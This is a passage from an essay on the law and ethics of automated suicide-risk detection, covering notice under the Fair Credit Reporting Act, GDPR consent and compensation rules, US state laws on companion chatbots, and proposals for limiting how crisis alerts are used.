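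American law usefully adds notice at the moment of harm. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer or employer that turns someone down because of a report from a consumer reporting agency must tell them and name the agency, so they can dispute errors. This would reach Tom when he most needed to know, without sending psychiatric notices to thousands of other people. However, the law doesn't apply if the insurer scanned his posts itself, and brokers often deny that they are reporting agencies. Spokeo had marketed profiles to recruiters, drawing partly on social networks. In 2012 it paid $800,000 to settle a case in which the Federal Trade Commission argued that it was a reporting agency.

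Compensation is the last remedy, and Tom may never get it. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that people seeking compensation for a GDPR breach must show that it harmed them, but that the harm doesn't have to be serious. The case was brought by a man whom an algorithm used by Austria's postal service had labelled as likely to support a political party he found offensive. Tom could therefore claim for his distress if he ever found out about the label. He could claim more for a higher premium, but he would have to prove that the label caused it.

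### When waiting for consent could cost a life

The main objection to strict consent rules is that they would block help for people in danger. Many people refuse when asked, as did most of the emergency patients whom Eichstaedt and colleagues approached. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might well have refused too.

People welcome unsolicited warnings in other areas of medicine. Loch and colleagues describe a doctor who spotted a suspicious mark on a football commentator's face while watching television and alerted him. It was skin cancer, and the commentator later invited the doctor onto his programme to thank him. But a psychiatric warning is different because of stigma, and a program that scans millions of people makes far more mistakes than a single doctor who writes to one person.

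European law makes the problem worse than it needs to be. The GDPR allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A suicidal adult typing a message may be able to consent, so a company can't safely rely on this exception. Facebook left the EU out when it introduced its suicide detection system.

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. New York has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts since November 2025, and California has required them to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026. Neither law requires the user's consent before detection, which seems right when the response is to display a crisis line's phone number.

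That argument justifies a risk alert and a quick response, but not a permanent disorder label or any use of the alert by advertisers or insurers. A law could let a chatbot respond to an apparent crisis without prior consent. It could require users to choose in advance who else may hear of the crisis, as Trusted Contact does, with an exception for immediate danger. It could also forbid any other use of the alert and require its deletion after the emergency.

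In an article in The Psychologist, Knowles, a critic of Samaritans Radar, points out that many people who already seek help can't get it. The article cites a suggestion that 75% of people with mental health problems in England may not get the treatment they need. She thinks programs like Radar mostly comfort worried onlookers. That is too harsh on a system that reaches someone like Rottenberg in time, but another alert would add nothing for the many people already on a waiting list.
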